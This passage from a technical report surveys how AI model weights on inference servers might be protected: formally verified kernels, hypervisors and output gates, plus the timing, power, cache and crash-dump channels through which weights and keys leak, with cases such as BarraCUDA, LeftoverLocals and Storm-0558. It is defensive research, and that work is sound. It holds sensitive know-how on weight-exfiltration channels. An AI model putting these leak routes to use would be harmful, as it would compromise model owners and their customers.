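Moving the proof to another type of processor has taken years. The 2013 proof was for 32-bit Arm chips. Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs, has since extended them to AArch64, the 64-bit version, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It finished the correctness proof in 2024, the integrity proof in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in August 2026 (Proofcraft, 2026). Whether seL4 is "verified" therefore depends on the property, the processor and the configuration.

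### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

A hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, often for different customers. In December 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a proof for a component that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses in its cloud. AWS made the component generally available in June 2026 on all machines with its Graviton5 processor.

The engine sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach. Saidi describes it in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* as the only component that mediates access to customers' data. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through the engine's small interface, so the isolation depends on much less code being correct. SeKVM, a research system discussed below, had already divided its hypervisor in the same way.

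Mulligan describes the confidentiality property as indistinguishability "up-to permitted flows of declassified information". Roughly, let s ≈ t mean that the observer can't tell two states apart, and let D(s) be the information that the next step may release. Then

if s ≈ t and D(s) = D(t), then s′ ≈ t′,

where s′ and t′ are the states after the step. This is delimited release applied one step at a time. Some release is unavoidable, because a virtual machine that asks the hypervisor for a service has to reveal the request. A reader who wants to know how strong the theorem is therefore needs the full definition of D. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

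Mulligan put the proof at about 260,000 lines, and by 2026 Chong, Dockins and colleagues put it at 330,000. These lines include specifications as well as proofs, and are written in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that the seL4 team used. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour. The proof includes a model of the Graviton5 processor and of the Rust code. AWS used separate verification systems for the engine's locks and other tools for coordinating several processors. One of these systems is Verus, which Parno's *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (2026) describes as an automatic checker for Rust programs.

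The announcement claimed correctness "for all operations", but later accounts describe narrower coverage. Chong and colleagues list as covered the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls, and some fault-handling code. They leave PCI device and virtual interrupt controller management to future work. AWS also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

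The missing PCI code matters for AI because GPUs normally connect to a server over PCI. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of AWS slides, mentions the need to hide model weights from operators a few pages after its claims about the proof. But the proof is about virtual machines on a Graviton5 processor, and a model as large as the example server's runs mostly on accelerators.

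Even if the theorem covered PCI, the customer would still be responsible for the release policy. If an inference program inside a virtual machine sends the weights file to a client over its own network connection, the hypervisor has still isolated the virtual machine from its neighbours. The theorem would help protect the weights from co-tenants and the rest of the hypervisor, but someone would have to prove separately what the program releases.

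### Proofs that include the application

Microsoft Research's Ironclad Apps (2014) verified four small applications and the operating system, network driver and cryptographic code beneath them, all down to assembly instructions. One application was a notary that signs documents with a secret key. Its specification declares the signature as a permitted release of information derived from the key, and the proof shows that the key affects the network output in no other way. A server holding model weights needs the same structure, with sampled tokens in place of signatures.

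Ironclad had about 7,000 lines of code and took roughly three person-years of work. The team kept the effort to this level partly by using automatic provers, which find most of the small proof steps without human help, and by choosing small applications. Ironclad's theorem assumes that the verification tools and the model of the hardware are correct.

Researchers have also verified confidentiality in larger applications. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) lists a conference management system and a social platform, both of which control what different users may learn from shared data. These systems resemble a query service more than a kernel does, although neither computes its answers from billions of secret numbers.

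Another approach avoids proving most of the application correct. *A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions* (2016) considers a program in an enclave on a machine whose operating system may be hostile. The program may communicate only through a small runtime library. The library needs to be verified only once, and an automatic tool checks the application's machine code for writes or jumps that would bypass it. The rest of the application may have bugs, because the library encrypts everything that leaves the enclave. An output gate has a similar role, but it must also restrict what the messages contain, since the client who receives them may be the attacker.

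### Kernels, enclaves and confidential virtual machines

CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale University, has a confidentiality proof for a version with about 3,000 lines of C and assembly. A verified compiler extends the proof to the compiled assembly, so the theorem doesn't depend on an ordinary compiler being correct. However, the proof covers isolation only on a single processor with messaging between programs disabled, and a gate needs that messaging. The Yale team later proved functional correctness, but not confidentiality, for a multiprocessor version of about 6,500 lines.

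Komodo (2017) replaced much of the enclave hardware with a small verified program written in Arm assembly. The operating system is the hostile observer, and it can create enclaves, interrupt them and take back their memory. The proof allows the operating system to see the value an enclave returns and whether it stopped normally or because of a fault. These disclosures would need scrutiny on a weight server, because an inference program could encode weights in its return values.

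SeKVM, from Columbia University, is an adapted version of KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel. Linux is far too large to verify, so the team moved the code that controls access to virtual machines' memory into a core of 3,800 lines, which runs at a higher privilege level than the rest of Linux. The proof took about two person-years. It treats all the code outside the core as hostile, and allows a virtual machine's data to leave the core in encrypted form. According to the 2026 survey, the proofs also cover a relaxed memory model, in which processors may see one another's writes in different orders. Modern multiprocessor chips behave this way, so a proof that assumes a single order can miss real leaks.

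In 2022 a team from Columbia and Arm verified an early version of the firmware for Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. This design lets an untrusted hypervisor allocate memory and processor time to a virtual machine but not read the virtual machine's contents. The proof covers the firmware's C and assembly code together. It depends on the processor and on other privileged firmware, which a weight server's owner would have to add to the trusted computing base.

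### Down to the circuit

Knox (2022) and Parfait (2024), from MIT and collaborators, come closest to the simulation-based property. They verify hardware security modules, small devices that hold a secret such as a signing key and use it on request. The property they prove, information-preserving refinement, requires the device to implement its specification correctly and to reveal nothing more through its wires than the specification's answers reveal.

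The proof uses an emulator, a simulator that has to reproduce the signals on the output wires at every clock cycle. Suppose a chip implements the two-parameter server with a = 3 and b = 5. The emulator doesn't know these numbers but can query the ideal service:

1. It starts a copy of the chip with a = 0 and b = 0.
2. It passes the attacker's input signals to this copy as they arrive.
3. When the copy has read a complete query, such as x = 1, the emulator sends x = 1 to the ideal service and receives 8.
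4. When the copy is about to send its own answer, 0, the emulator sends 8 instead.

If no attacker can distinguish the emulator from the real chip, the chip's signals reveal only the answers. If the real chip multiplied by 3 more slowly than by 0, its answer would arrive a few cycles later than the emulator's, and the proof would fail. The method covers timing on the wires, but not power use or radio emissions.

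Parfait splits the proof into levels, from the specification through the software to the processor, so that engineers can reuse the hardware proof for another application. One of its devices, which signs certificates, has a specification of about 40 lines and an implementation of 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Someone who accepts the proof's assumptions has to read only the specification to know what the device releases.

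| System | Property | Verified code | Main assumptions or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2013) | Intransitive noninterference | 8,830 lines of C | Compiler, assembly and boot code; one processor; no direct memory access |
| Ironclad Apps | Noninterference except for declared releases | About 7,000 lines, down to assembly | Hardware model; verification tools |
| CertiKOS | Isolation between programs | About 3,000 lines of C and assembly | One processor; no messages between programs |
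| Komodo | Noninterference between an enclave and the operating system, with exceptions | A monitor in Arm assembly | Hardware model; one processor |
| SeKVM | Confidentiality of virtual machines, with encrypted exports | 3,800 lines of C and assembly | Hardware and boot process |
| Arm's firmware | Confidentiality of protected virtual machines | An early version, in C and assembly | Hardware and other firmware |
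| Parfait | Information-preserving refinement | 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 of Verilog | Attacker sees only digital signals |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Confidentiality up to permitted flows | Core operations, in Rust | Compiler and hardware; PCI devices still to come |

### What carries over to a weight server

The output gate is the best candidate for a full proof because its logic might fit in 300 lines. The seL4 correctness proof covered about 350 lines of C per person-year, and the figure for Ironclad was about 2,300 lines. At those rates, proving the gate would take one person between two months and a year. The estimate is rough because both projects also had to build tools, and the gate would need a proved network interface.

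Speed is a practical difficulty. The example server sends 250 billion tokens a day, or about 2.9 million a second. A gate running on a simple 100-megahertz processor like Parfait's would have only 35 clock cycles for each token. With a hundred gates in parallel, each would have about 3,500 cycles per token, which seems feasible. Each account would always have to use the same gate, so that a single count could be kept for its budget.

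A verified kernel or hypervisor could also isolate the ordinary software on the server's main processors. The GPUs are much harder to verify. At seL4's rate, proving a million-line GPU driver correct would take about 2,800 person-years. The proof would also need a formal model of the GPU's instructions and firmware, which chip makers don't publish. An NVIDIA B200 has 208 billion transistors, so a proof in the style of Parfait, from the specification down to the wires, is infeasible for now.

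In June 2026, RAND published a study on the broader question of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, as quoted in Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). For its secure inference data centres, RAND recommended in August that designers start with a minimal set of purpose-built features, follow them from concept to circuit, and use formal methods for the components that need high assurance. An owner who follows this advice gives up most of today's serving software instead of trying to verify it.

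### Keeping the GPU outside the proof

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write a machine's memory without going through the main processor. GPUs and network cards need it because copying large amounts of data through the processor would be too slow. It also lets them bypass the page tables, the lists a kernel uses to control which memory each program can reach.

Suppose the weights occupy addresses 1,000 to 1,999. The page tables stop the delivery program from reading address 1,500. But if that program controls the network card, it can make the card send the contents of that address to a client. A proof about the page tables would still be valid, because its model includes only memory accesses by the processor.

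Most server chips include an IOMMU, a unit that checks the addresses devices use. If the IOMMU's table allows the card to use only addresses 5,000 to 5,099, the IOMMU blocks the request for address 1,500. A proof that covers DMA must show that only the kernel can change this table, that the table never lets the card reach the weights, and that the protection is active before any device starts. Murray and colleagues suggested using IOMMUs to relax their ban on DMA. SeKVM's verified core controls the equivalent unit on Arm processors, and Ironclad used a similar hardware feature to protect its memory from the network card.

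The same method can remove the GPU from part of the proof. The IOMMU restricts the GPU to the inference partition's memory. The verifier then treats the GPU, its driver and its firmware as hostile parts of that partition, and must prove the unwinding condition for every action their connections allow. Since the inference partition may send only to the gate, a malicious driver could fill the gate's buffer with weights but couldn't deliver them to the client by another route.

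This argument requires a complete list of the GPU's connections. GPUs often exchange data with each other over dedicated links, and some can exchange it directly with network cards. Either path may bypass the IOMMU that the verifier modelled. On the example server, the links between GPUs would have to stay inside the inference partition, and the owner would have to disconnect any direct path to a card that reaches the outside. Placing the gate on a separate machine makes the connections easier to check, because a technician can trace the cables.

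Treating the GPU as hostile helps only with the claim that nothing bypasses the gate. Confidentiality between customers who share a GPU still depends on the GPU, so the owner may prefer to give each security domain its own machines. Whether each token is the one the weights and seed produce also depends on the GPU, because the gate can't check this.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems have made proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. They show, for example, that single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash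 with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof could help rule out prompts that run an attacker's code on a server that holds the weights. It doesn't establish confidentiality, since a program without memory errors can still send the weights to a client.

Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the unmodified machine code of Signal's encryption library, including the secrecy of the handshake that sets up a conversation (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) also uses AI agents, to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, on RISC-V processors.

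These results make the person-year estimates for a gate or a driver look too high, perhaps by a large factor. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. For a weight server, this means that the million lines of a GPU driver may soon be less of an obstacle than the lack of an accurate model of the GPU, which no prover can write without the manufacturer's designs.

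## Timing and hardware channels that proofs leave out

Even an accurate model of a GPU's instructions might leave out how long they take and how much power they use. A functional model describes the contents of a machine's memory and registers and how each instruction changes them. It doesn't include a clock or a cache, so theorems about it don't cover timing or cache behavior.

Suppose the two-parameter server multiplies by repeated addition, so that the number of clock ticks needed to compute ax equals a. A client sends x = 1. The models (3, 5) and (1, 7) both return 8, but the first takes three ticks and the second takes one. A client who times the answer learns a, then subtracts it from 8 to get b. A proof that the client sees only the permitted answer would still be valid, because the view V in the proof contains the 8 but not its arrival time.

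*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges that the approach behind seL4's proofs "has no concept of time" and so can't support any claim about timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) explains that the instruction set, the contract between hardware and software, deliberately leaves timing unspecified so that manufacturers can build faster chips that still run old programs. Caches and branch predictors exist only to make programs faster, so a program can detect what they contain by timing itself.

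Buckley and colleagues also distinguish side channels, through which honest programs leak information accidentally, from covert channels, through which hostile programs signal deliberately. An intruder who controls the inference stack but can't get past the output gate would need a covert channel. Covert channels are usually much faster than side channels because the sender can choose the clearest signal.

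### What researchers have recovered

**Shared caches and memory.** A cache keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor. If two programs share a cache, each can displace the other's data, and the resulting delays can reveal which parts of memory a program has used. This reveals little about the weights, because ordinary matrix multiplication reads them in the same order whatever their values, but the order does depend on the sizes of the matrices. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) used a shared processor cache to reduce the possible architectures of VGG, an image-recognition network, from more than 10³⁵ to 16, but did not recover its weights.

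Weights can leak if their values change which code runs. For example, an activation function may use different code for positive and negative inputs. A hostile operating system can see which memory pages an enclave uses, and could use this to learn the sign of the function's input, wx + b. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights through this kind of leak, called a controlled channel. Rowhammer accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and which bits flip depends partly on the data stored nearby. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) cites an attack called DeepSteal that used Rowhammer to extract weights.

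In speculative execution, a processor guesses which instructions come next and starts running them early. It discards the results of wrong guesses, but traces remain in the cache. The most relevant results concern keys, not weights. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Foreshadow, which recovered keys from Intel's SGX enclaves, and SgxPectre, which leaked other enclave secrets. An attacker with the key that signs attestation documents could impersonate a genuine enclave and request the weights' decryption key from the key service.

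Response time can reveal information about the weights. Some systems skip multiplications by zero, so a neuron with weights (3, 0, 0, 5) needs two multiplications, while one with weights (3, 1, 0, 5) needs three. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar weakness because they send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and tokens sent to the same one may have to queue. The delays depend on both the weights and the text, including other customers' text if the server processes it in the same batch.

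The evidence on these channels is thin. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) lists Sparse-LeakyNets, an attack that leaks user data by using timing to predict how a small embedded network classified an input. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, nobody has systematically studied what attention, the key-value cache or speculative decoding (drafting several tokens ahead and checking them) leaks from an enclave.

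**Power and electromagnetic emissions.** A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the numbers it processes. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict the signal for each possible value of a weight and pick the value whose prediction best fits the measurements. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from image networks on two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. The attack required physical access, several days of measurements, and then five or six minutes of computation per weight.

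Recovering the example server's 500 billion weights at five minutes each would take one machine 4.8 million years. Recovering the 262,144 numbers in an adapter for one matrix would take two and a half years, or nine days on 100 machines. These figures show only the difference in scale, since a large GPU would be much harder to measure.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, which do most of the matrix multiplication in large models. They recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a small network on a Jetson Orin Nano, with far fewer measurements than before. However, they had to set some inputs to zero, which a language model's client can't do because every token has a fixed embedding.

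The researchers also placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They assumed they already knew seven weights in each of three matrices and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They don't consider this attack practical yet.

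Other work has recovered less. *Guess My Weight* (2026) recovers a single weight from power measurements, and *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) infers a network's architecture from a GPU's magnetic emissions.

**Physical attacks on enclave memory.** Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network from PCIe traffic, is the clearest demonstration because the reconstruction was lossless. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* cites HyperTheft, which recovered weights by observing memory from outside the protected program. Encrypting the memory may not be enough, because if the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, an observer can see when a value repeats.

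### Prompts leak more easily than weights

Reported side-channel attacks on language models often target users' text. *SLAC* (2026) recovers a language model's inputs and outputs through a cache that the CPU and GPU share on Apple's M-series chips. It also recovers the connections in graph networks, typically finding over 94% of a node's neighbours. Horvath and colleagues needed only the radio signal from the hardware running Llama to count the tokens the model generated.

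Prompts are easier targets than weights because they are short and affect which memory the model reads. A model first looks up each token's embedding in a table, so the row it reads identifies the token. On the example server, a 1,000-token prompt contains at most 17,600 bits, compared with 8 trillion bits for the weights. Customers have good reason to worry about such leaks, but an attack that recovers a conversation may reveal nothing useful about the weights.

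### Adding time to the observer's view

To cover timing, the specification must record when each message arrives as well as what it contains:

V(w, x, r, s) = ((m₁, t₁), (m₂, t₂), …),

where message mᵢ arrives at time tᵢ. The earlier condition can then stay the same: two models that give the same permitted answers must look identical to the client.

The server that multiplies by repeated addition now fails, because the client sees (8, 3) for one model and (8, 1) for the other. It passes if it always answers at tick 10, provided that no calculation takes longer than that. The specification has to include this worst-case time as a proved bound or an assumption.

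A co-tenant's view should include the times of its own memory accesses, and that view must satisfy noninterference. If customers' requests can delay one another, the owner can declare a coarse measure of the delay in the release policy and count the bits it reveals.

Power and radio emissions could also be part of V, but nobody has a model of a data-centre GPU accurate enough for a proof. The specification can instead state how close an attacker may get, and testers can compare measurements from runs with fixed weights and runs with random weights. Horvath and colleagues used this test to find leaks. A difference proves that information is escaping, but finding none doesn't rule out leaks that the testers' equipment missed.

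### Constant-time code and leakage contracts

Constant-time code avoids branches, memory addresses and variable-speed instructions that depend on a secret. The server would compute max(0, z) with one instruction instead of a branch. It would also multiply by zero weights instead of skipping them, which gives up some of the speed gained from sparsity. Mixture-of-experts models would lose much more speed. If a model normally uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, running all of them to hide the choice would take 32 times as much work in those layers.

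A compiler can undo these precautions by turning a safe instruction back into a branch. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) shows how to prove that a compiler preserves timing security, and argues that interactive programs need a broader definition of it than the one cryptographers use. A weight server needs the broader definition because its running time may depend on how many tokens it releases.

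The processor also has to behave as the programmer expects. A leakage contract states what its timing may reveal. Let L(s) be the list of everything the contract allows to leak when a program starts in state s, such as the branches taken and the addresses used. The proof then has two parts:

- For the hardware: if L(s) = L(s′), the program takes the same time from both states.
- For the software: L(s) is the same whatever the weights are.

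A proof can show that a program's branches and memory addresses don't depend on the weights. If a hardware contract also guarantees that running time depends only on branches and addresses, then the running time doesn't depend on the weights. A chip that multiplies faster when an operand is zero would violate that contract, so its running time could leak information about the weights even if the proof about the program is correct.

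*Granite* (2026) reports the first modular proofs of this kind that extend from digital circuits through the instruction set to software. The method is promising for an output gate on a simple processor, but applying it to a commercial GPU would require the manufacturer's circuit designs.

### Time protection

Constant-time code works only if every program that handles the secret follows the rules. Time protection instead makes the operating system isolate programs from one another, even if one of them is hostile. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed it and built a version in seL4 for Arm and x86 processors. Suppose the kernel is about to switch from the inference stack to the delivery program:

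1. It has already **partitioned** the large caches, so each program has its own part.
2. It **flushes** the small caches and predictors inside the processor core, which are too small to divide.
3. It **pads** the switch to a fixed length. If flushing takes between 10 and 50 microseconds, depending on what the inference stack did, the delivery program always starts after 50.

Closing these channels requires hardware support. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors the group tested had no way to flush some of this state, so some channels stayed open. Researchers at ETH Zürich added an instruction called fence.t to an open-source RISC-V processor to do the flushing and padding. Buckley and colleagues report that it added very little complexity to the chip and took no longer than flushing the data cache alone.

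Proving that time protection works is hard because nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly how a processor orders its memory accesses. Buckley and colleagues avoid this problem by reasoning about touched addresses, the set of all locations that a program might use. If the inference stack is assigned addresses 1,000 to 1,999, the verifier shows that the stack can't touch any others. The order of accesses within that range then doesn't matter, as long as the hardware partitions, flushes and pads correctly.

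The proof of time protection for seL4 isn't finished. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, explains that adding touched addresses to the existing proofs left more than 685 breakages after the team had repaired some. The team then changed its approach. In September, the proofs for the abstract specification and the C code were both still unfinished. The first theorem will cover only partitions that never communicate, on a single RISC-V core.

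A weight server's partitions have to communicate. Even a one-way connection through shared memory can leak information back to the sender, which can detect how the receiver's reads change the cache. Copying data between separate buffers removed the leak in tests but added about 19 to 34% overhead per page. The researchers who ran those tests are now trying a cache with adjustable partitions that can be flushed separately.

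An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the gate on a separate machine, where it shares no cache or processor core with the inference stack. The main remaining connection is the network cable, and the owner can control when data is sent over it.

### Regular traffic

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) places a separate programmable network device between a server and the outside world. The device sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals and fills gaps with dummy data, so someone watching the network sees the same pattern whatever the server does. With the device in place, fine-tuning two Llama 3 models took 2.1 to 4.1% longer, and peak throughput fell by 1.4% when the smaller model answered queries in batches. The design assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware.

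A chat service would probably need more dummy data, because demand varies during the day. Services that stream answers often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of packaging, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). The example server would therefore send about 4.7 gigabits a second on average. Constantly sending three times that much would still fit on one 100-gigabit link.

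Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway at the edge of a data centre that changes the timing of packets and overwrites header fields where a sender could hide data. They designed it to verify international agreements, so both sides contribute to the random numbers it writes. The gateway doesn't remove messages hidden in the answers themselves. The paper describes a design, not a working device.

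Clients are harder to protect against than network watchers, because they can tell real tokens from dummy data. Suppose the gate sends each client a token every 20 milliseconds, or nothing if the token isn't ready. Each interval can reveal one bit, so an intruder could signal at 50 bits a second to one accomplice, or 50,000 bits a second to a thousand accomplices. If the gate waits for the whole answer and sends it without gaps, only the starting time can vary. With 60 possible starting times, the choice of time reveals at most 5.9 bits per answer, but clients have to wait longer for the first word.

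### Different limits for keys and weights

A leak of 1 kilobit per second may sound dangerous, but it would take a very long time to carry the example server's weights:

8 × 10¹² bits / 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 250 years.

A 256-bit key would take 0.256 seconds to transmit. According to MIRI, researchers have achieved the rate in the table's last column by making memory chips emit radio signals that passed through 15 centimetres of concrete.

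| Secret | At 1 kilobit per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 TB | 250 years | 2.5 years |
| Four-bit copy, 250 GB | 63 years | 8 months |
| Adapters, 4 GB | 1 year | 4 days |
| Decryption key, 256 bits | 0.26 seconds | 0.003 seconds |

To make a key last a year, the owner would have to limit leakage to one bit every 34 hours. Changing the key more often helps only if the thief has no copy of the weights encrypted with the old key. A specification should therefore set a separate limit for each secret and aim for zero leakage of keys.

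### Eliminating leaks or limiting their rate

Researchers disagree about whether to eliminate these channels or only limit how fast they leak information. In 2013, Murray and colleagues argued that ordinary hardware can't fully prevent timing channels, and that the best one could expect was to reduce the leakage rate to suit the risk. Two of them, Murray and Klein, later worked with Buckley on proving that such channels are absent.

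*Time Protection*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney group that develops seL4, argues for eliminating timing channels. The group says operating systems must enforce timing security without relying on applications to cooperate, because even trustworthy code can be turned against its owner. It accepts that complete protection is impossible on current hardware and wants the hardware to change.

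MIRI argues that tolerating a few kilobits per second makes protection much cheaper. Its calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits a channel's capacity C in terms of its bandwidth B and the ratio of signal power to noise power:

C = B log₂(1 + signal/noise).

Limiting a 1-gigahertz-wide radio channel to 1 kilobit per second requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. Metal enclosures weaken the signal, while jammers add noise. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the computers they protect, but this figure comes from a three-week study. The estimate also assumes an opponent who loses if caught once, as a government cheating on a treaty might. A thief who already has the weights may not care about being caught.

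Limiting the rate of leakage seems reasonable for the weights because they are large, but it can't protect a short key. An owner can combine a rate limit with a proof that covers timing by keeping the key in a small separate device that decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU machines. The device would need the proof's stronger guarantee, and could be simple enough for such a proof. The GPU machines would never hold the key, so the rate limit would only have to protect the weights.

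Any such limit for GPUs would still be an estimate. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, concludes that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and that it is hard for outsiders to study because its designs are secret. The lack of a published attack that recovers a large model's weights from a data-centre GPU is therefore only weak evidence that none is possible.

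## Logs, telemetry, crash dumps and debugging interfaces

Diagnostic tools exist to copy a server's internal state to a place where people can read it. An engineer investigating a crash can copy the server's memory with an ordinary tool, whereas side-channel attacks on weights take special equipment or great patience. The copies usually travel over management networks to storage and monitoring systems, so they don't pass through the output gate.

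### How diagnostic data escapes

When a program fails, the operating system can save a copy of its memory, called a core dump or crash dump. On the example server, a dump of one GPU's memory could hold up to 183 GB, including that GPU's share of the weights. Crashes are common. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in very large AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly.

Data in memory can also be copied without a crash. If memory runs short, the operating system moves some of its contents to a swap file on disk, where they can remain after the program ends. A checkpoint saves a program's state so that it can resume later, and may include the weights or the key-value cache.

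Engineers also track down numerical errors with tensor dumps, which are saved copies of the arrays that pass between a model's layers. As with recorded activations, the inputs and outputs of one matrix multiplication are enough to calculate the weight matrix. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the input and output files would total only 268 MB.

Error messages are smaller but easier to overlook. Programs often print the values they were handling when they failed, and when PyTorch prints a large matrix, it shows 36 of the numbers by default. Profilers record which operations ran and for how long, while performance counters count events such as memory accesses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that memory dumps and performance counters can bypass an enclave's boundary on the GPU. Management controllers report temperature, fan speed and a coarse version of the power measurements used in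 a power attack. An administrator with a remote shell, which runs typed commands on a distant machine, may be able to copy the weights file directly.

### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The group, which investigators linked to China, had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens, the digital credentials that identify users to a mail server. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US public-private panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable.

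In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave this account of the theft:

1. In April 2021 the signing system crashed and produced a dump. The software should have removed the key from it, but an error that depended on the timing of events left the key in.
2. Staff moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. A scanner that looks for credentials missed the key.
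3. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft called this the most probable route, but had no logs of the theft because it hadn't kept them long enough.

Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November 2023 but corrected its public account only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. According to the correction, the timing error affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether it contained the key. Microsoft did not prohibit moving dumps out at the time, though it does now. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out and that the hackers had found it in a debugging environment.

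The Cyber Safety Review Board was more sceptical, reporting that Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer, and did not know how or when the group got the key. The Board also reports that Microsoft no longer considered the crash-dump theory more probable than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the correction. BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure* describes the route as still unknown in the public record. The case therefore doesn't prove that crash dumps leak keys, but Microsoft's investigators found that route plausible and lacked the records to confirm it or rule it out.

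Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has since moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, where they are replaced automatically, and one of its signing services into confidential virtual machines. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* says that about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, its business identity system, have also moved to confidential computing. A key that stays inside a separate module can't appear in a dump of the server's memory, but model weights can, because they must be in GPU memory.

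Scanning dumps for secrets is also less promising for weights than for keys. A scanner can search for a known key or a standard key format, but almost any block of numbers in a weight server's memory could be weights or activations.

### LeftoverLocals

In the second case, data leaked without a crash. Each of a GPU's many compute units has a small, fast local memory that programs use for temporary data. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes how a program of fewer than ten lines could read what another user's program had left in this memory. The attacker only needed permission to run programs on the same GPU, and the victim had almost no way to notice.

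An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in all. In the test, the victim ran a language model with 7 billion parameters and roughly 33 layers. The attacker got about 181 MB per query by reading this memory once per layer, including around 80 MB of weights.

The researchers used these weights only to identify the model, which was public. They then read the 4 KB vector that entered its last layer, downloaded that layer's weights, and calculated the victim's answer token by token. If the model had been secret, the 80 MB would have been a leak of about 1% of the model, at one byte per weight. The researchers did not report trying to collect the rest.

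Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the announcement by the security company where both worked, covers tests of 11 devices from seven manufacturers. This was the position in early 2024:

| Manufacturer | Finding | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Leak on several devices, including the M2 MacBook Air | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; some older devices patched |
| AMD | Leak | None at first; later an optional operating mode |
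| Qualcomm | Leak | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | None in the tests, but Google found a leak on other models | Driver update in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA, Arm | None; both companies said their devices were unaffected | None needed |
| Intel | None in the tests; no reply from the company | None |

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears registers between them. AMD's bulletin on a related leak, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, describes the mode in the same words and adds that it is off by default, so owners of GPUs that support it may still have to turn it on. SentinelOne's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2023-4969*, lists AMD's data-centre GPUs from the MI100 to the MI300X among the affected products. Trail of Bits thought that large cloud providers were unlikely to let customers share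 a GPU in a vulnerable way, but could not confirm it.

Some drivers for AMD GPUs tried to protect local memory by running a separate small program to clear it after each job, but an attacker's program could run between the job and the clearing. A specification should therefore require the GPU to finish a job and clear its local memory as one indivisible step. If programmers clear the memory themselves, a compiler may delete the clearing instructions if nothing reads the memory afterwards.

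### Leaving the tools out

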